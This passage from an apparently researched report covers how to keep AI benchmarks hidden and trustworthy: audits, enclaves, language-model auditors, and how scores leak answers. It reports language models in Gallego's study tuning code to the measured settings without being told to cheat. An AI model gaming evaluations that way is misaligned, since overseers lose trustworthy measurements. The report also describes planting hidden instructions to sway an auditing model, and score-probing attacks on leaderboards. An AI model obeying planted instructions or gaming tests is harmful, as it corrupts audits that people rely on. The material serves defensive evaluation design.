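Rajore and colleagues describe two versions of this audit for TRUCE. The simpler one assumes that the dataset's owner may be careless but is honest. The auditor names random positions in the dataset, and the owner sends the items at those positions. A dishonest owner could send better items that aren't in the dataset at all, so in the other version the owner commits to every item before the auditor names any positions. If 100 random items all pass, the auditor can conclude that at least 95% of the dataset is good, except with a probability of about

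0.95^100 ≈ 0.006

This is the chance that a dataset with 5% bad items would pass one audit. An owner that secretly put 100 such datasets through separate audits would have a 45% chance of getting at least one through, so the owner should announce each audit beforehand.

The owner could still have a good dataset audited and then score models on a different one. To prevent this, Rajore and colleagues have the owner give the auditor and the developers the same commitment to the dataset. When the owner scores a model, a zero-knowledge proof or an enclave confirms that the score came from the committed dataset.

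The audit can also run in an enclave or a multi-party protocol, so that the auditor learns only whether the dataset passed. This works for anything a program can check, such as duplicate questions or missing answers. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a similar arrangement for checking what AI data centres are computing. The inspected side first hands over signed hashes of its records. The inspector then picks a random subset of the records, and the inspected side enters them into a secure environment. That environment releases only a report in an agreed format.

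### A language model as the auditor

The AI-assisted review of FrontierMath showed that a language model can sometimes judge whether the reference answer to a hard question is right, which ordinary programs can't do.

*Auditor-in-a-Box* (2026) proposes putting an open-weight language model in an enclave to inspect private material. Both sides sign a plan that lists the inputs, the prompts and code to run, and the outputs to release. The enclave then runs only that plan on their private data. A short conventional program at the end can limit the output to a single bit, so even a misbehaving model can't release more than that in one run.

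The proposal is mainly about monitoring chat logs and auditing AI companies. *Enabling Verifiably-Scoped Monitoring through Large Language Models and Trusted Compute* uses the same kind of signed plan to let a company check that an AI laboratory monitors its chats only for agreed purposes. But the design would also suit a hidden test. The enclave would check the 500 items against the evaluator's commitment, and the model would solve each question and compare its answer with the key. The plan might allow the enclave to release only whether more than 25 answers differed from the key. The model could inspect the whole test without any person having to see it.

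The model will sometimes be wrong, so the proposal allows appeals. A side the model flags can submit a small correction to its data, or a second question whose answer clears up the misunderstanding. The enclave records appeals in a public log, which would expose someone who kept trying small changes until one passed.

*Auditor-in-a-Box* lists several weaknesses in its design. It depends on the enclave's hardware, with all the problems described earlier, and the model may lack the ability or background information to answer. Since the model's weights are public, a dishonest evaluator could practise on its own copy until it found hidden instructions that reliably made the model approve a bad test. As defences, the paper suggests choosing among several models at random at the last moment and letting each side add a filter that the other can't inspect. A successful run shows only that the agreed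 check took place, and something improper could still have happened elsewhere. The prototype runs in a real enclave, but anyone can sign in as either party and see both sides' data, and no hostile party has seriously tested it.

*Agentic Witnessing* (Rowstron, 2026) provides some evidence on how well such an auditor judges. Rowstron tested a similar system on the code behind 21 published computer-science papers. A second model asked the questions and wrote the verdicts, and the auditing model could answer only true, false, unsure or error. Each answer carries at most two bits, so a limit of 40 questions caps the leak at 80 bits. When Rowstron paired each codebase with the wrong paper, the system concluded every time that the code didn't implement the paper.

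It was less consistent on vaguer questions, such as whether the code seemed complete. Between two runs on the same code, 18 of the 63 verdicts on these questions changed. The paper puts this at less than 20%, but it is 29%. The trial used an emulated enclave and sent material to Google's Gemini 3 Pro, so it tested the system's judgement rather than its secrecy. Rowstron concedes that the system can't keep out planted instructions, but it keeps a signed record of every file the auditing model read, which could later serve as evidence of cheating.

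For most hidden tests, a human audit of 30 random items still seems the better choice. A model in an enclave could also roughly check the remaining items.

### What a score gives away

Publicly opened items are no longer secret, so the evaluator can commit to 530 items, let the random draw choose 30 for the audit, and score models on the other 500. If each item costs $300, the audit uses up $9,000 worth of items. An auditor bound by a confidentiality agreement can keep the opened items private, but then readers have to trust the auditor.

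Scores also reveal something about the test, even if nobody opens an item. With 500 four-option questions, the answer key contains 2 bits per question, or 1,000 bits. The amount that one run can reveal depends on what the evaluator reports:

| What the evaluator reports | Most it can reveal per run |
|---|---|
| Right or wrong for each item | 500 bits |
| Separate scores for ten subjects of 50 items each | 57 bits |
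| Exact total score | 9 bits |
| Total rounded to the nearest 5 percentage points | 4.4 bits |
| Pass or fail | 1 bit |

If the evaluator reports item-by-item results, a developer can recover the whole key in three runs by answering A to everything, then B, then C. Any question marked wrong all three times has the answer D. If the evaluator reports only exact totals, the 9-bit limit means the developer needs at least 112 runs. The true minimum is probably closer to 200, because most guesses score near 125, so each total reveals only about 5 bits.

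A cheater can raise its score without recovering the answer key. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack on tests with two possible answers per question. The attacker submits many random answer sheets, keeps those that score above 50%, and answers each question by majority vote among them. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (Zheng, 2015) reports a simulation with 1,000 questions in which this attack raised the score from 50% to 80% within 1,000 submissions. The attacker would still do no better than guessing on new questions.

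Raising a score through repeated submissions is harder when each question has more answer options. Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019), in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse*, prove that, in the worst case, the number of submissions needed for a given gain grows at least in proportion to the number of options. They also attacked ImageNet, where models sort 50,000 images into 1,000 categories. Their best attack gained only about 3 percentage points from 5,000 submissions, even though it started from a good model and considered only that model's most likely categories.

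The scoring formula can also give away answers. Log-loss penalizes a model based on the probability it gave to each correct answer. On a test with three yes-or-no questions, an attacker can choose probabilities so that a "no" on the first question adds 1 to the total penalty, a "no" on the second adds 2 and a "no" on the third adds 4. An extra penalty of 5 then means the answers are no, yes, no. *Label Inference Attacks from Log-loss Scores* (2021) shows that such attacks can recover every answer in a small number of submissions, even if the evaluator rounds the scores or adds noise. Evaluators of hidden tests should therefore report the number of correct answers instead of log-loss.

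Honest developers can exploit a test without meaning to. *ARC-AGI-2* explains that teams can learn about hidden tasks by seeing which changes raise their scores. *ARC Prize 2024* (2024) reports that four competitions had used the same 100 hidden tasks and given participants about 10,000 scores on them. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025) lists unlimited runs by developers as one way a benchmark can fail.

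Automated development makes this more likely. In *Gaming Without an Attacker*, Gallego (2026) had three leading language models repeatedly rewrite programs for graphics chips, keeping each new version that scored better. Nobody told the models to cheat, but 16 of the 53 programs that improved on the measured settings failed to show a similar gain on a setting held back for the end. In nine of the 16, the model had tuned the program specifically to the measured settings. These models received detailed feedback, but Gallego also proves that even one bit of feedback per round can add up. The possible inflation grows with the square root of the number of bits revealed, so 100 one-bit answers can inflate a score about ten times as much as one.

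### Coarse scores, submission limits and the Ladder

Rounding published scores to the nearest 5 points removes little useful information on a 500-item test, where chance alone can easily move a score by 4 points. But an attacker can get around the rounding by starting from answers that score just below a rounding boundary, where one more correct answer changes the published score.

Limiting submissions is more reliable. Five exact scores a year reveal at most 45 bits of information. The limit has to apply to the whole company, or a developer can get around it by opening more accounts. Evaluators can also use different items for feedback and for the final result. ARC Prize now has 120 tasks for interim scores and another 120 for final ones, according to *ARC Prize 2025*.

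Blum and Hardt's Ladder method allows many submissions but reports few new scores. The evaluator chooses a step size, say 2 percentage points. If a submission beats the developer's best published score by more than this step, the evaluator publishes the new score, rounded to a multiple of the step. Otherwise, the evaluator repeats the old score. If a developer's best published score is 70%, a submission that gets 71.4% still shows as 70%, while one that gets 72.6% shows as 72%.

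With 2-point steps, the published score can rise at most 50 times, however many submissions the developer makes. This leaves relatively few possible histories of feedback, and so relatively few models that the developer could have been led to submit. Ordinary statistics can then bound the error for all of them at once. With k submissions and n items, and a suitable step size, the published score is very likely to differ from the true accuracy of the best submission by no more than a constant times

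(log(kn) / n)^(1/3)

With exact scores, the majority-vote attack can produce an error that grows with √(k/n), where k is the number of submissions and n is the number of test items. On a 500-item test, going from 100 submissions to 10,000 multiplies that error by ten but raises the Ladder's error bound by less than a fifth.

The Ladder's guarantee is weak for small tests. Zheng estimates that the Ladder needs about 1,000 items for a precision of 10 percentage points and a million for 1 point, but this estimate leaves out constants and logarithms. Zheng's full formula requires about 25,000 items to guarantee 10-point precision with 95% confidence over 1,000 submissions, so it guarantees nothing useful for a test of 500 items.

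The Ladder does better in practice. In a simulation with 4,000 questions, Blum and Hardt found that the majority-vote attack gained little against a version that sets its own step size. They also replayed 1,785 real submissions to a competition on the contest website Kaggle, and the ranking barely changed. This suggests the Ladder would have done honest participants little harm, but it is weak evidence of protection, because hardly any overfitting had occurred. Zheng, however, raised the score on the self-adjusting version by swapping two answers at a time, and therefore recommends a fixed step. Multiple accounts also weaken the Ladder, since each has its own record to beat.

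The Ladder assumes a single ranking. If an evaluator publishes scores by subject, many more submissions can set some kind of record. Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, tested this on archived results from four language-model benchmarks. Their attack submitted thousands of random rules for sending each question to one of two real models, then combined the rules that had done well. The combined system falsely took first place in 95% of trials when the attacker saw subject scores for every submission that no earlier one had beaten in every subject, and in 48% when it saw only new record totals. They counted a first place as false if the system didn't also come first on held-out questions, and it never did. They propose a version of the Ladder for several rankings, which adds noise and publishes a result only if it is a clear improvement under some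 weighting of the subjects. It is still unclear how often ordinary development causes this problem. Studies that retested ImageNet models on new images found that the higher-scoring models mostly stayed ahead.

### Why enclaves and proofs don't stop this leak

An enclave hides everything except the agreed output, which here is the score. Feldman and colleagues point out that the majority-vote attack works without seeing any questions. A developer could submit a program that hashes each question together with a run number and uses the result to pick an answer. After learning the score of each run, the developer can build a final program that answers each question by majority vote among the runs that did well. The same attack works against secure multi-party computation, because it also reveals the score.

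A zero-knowledge proof that certifies a score still reveals whatever the score itself gives away, but the prover can reveal less by proving a less specific statement. A proof that the model got at least 350 of 500 items right reveals one bit, while a proof that it got exactly 355 right reveals up to nine bits.

An enclave can also enforce the limits. The agreed program could apply the Ladder and block any run after the fifth. It would need to read the previous best score and the number of runs from a public log, like the one suggested earlier for exposing unpublished runs. This is probably unnecessary for evaluations like the 2026 double-blind pilot, because lawyers and code reviewers already keep the number of runs low. It would matter much more for a leaderboard that accepts automated submissions every day.
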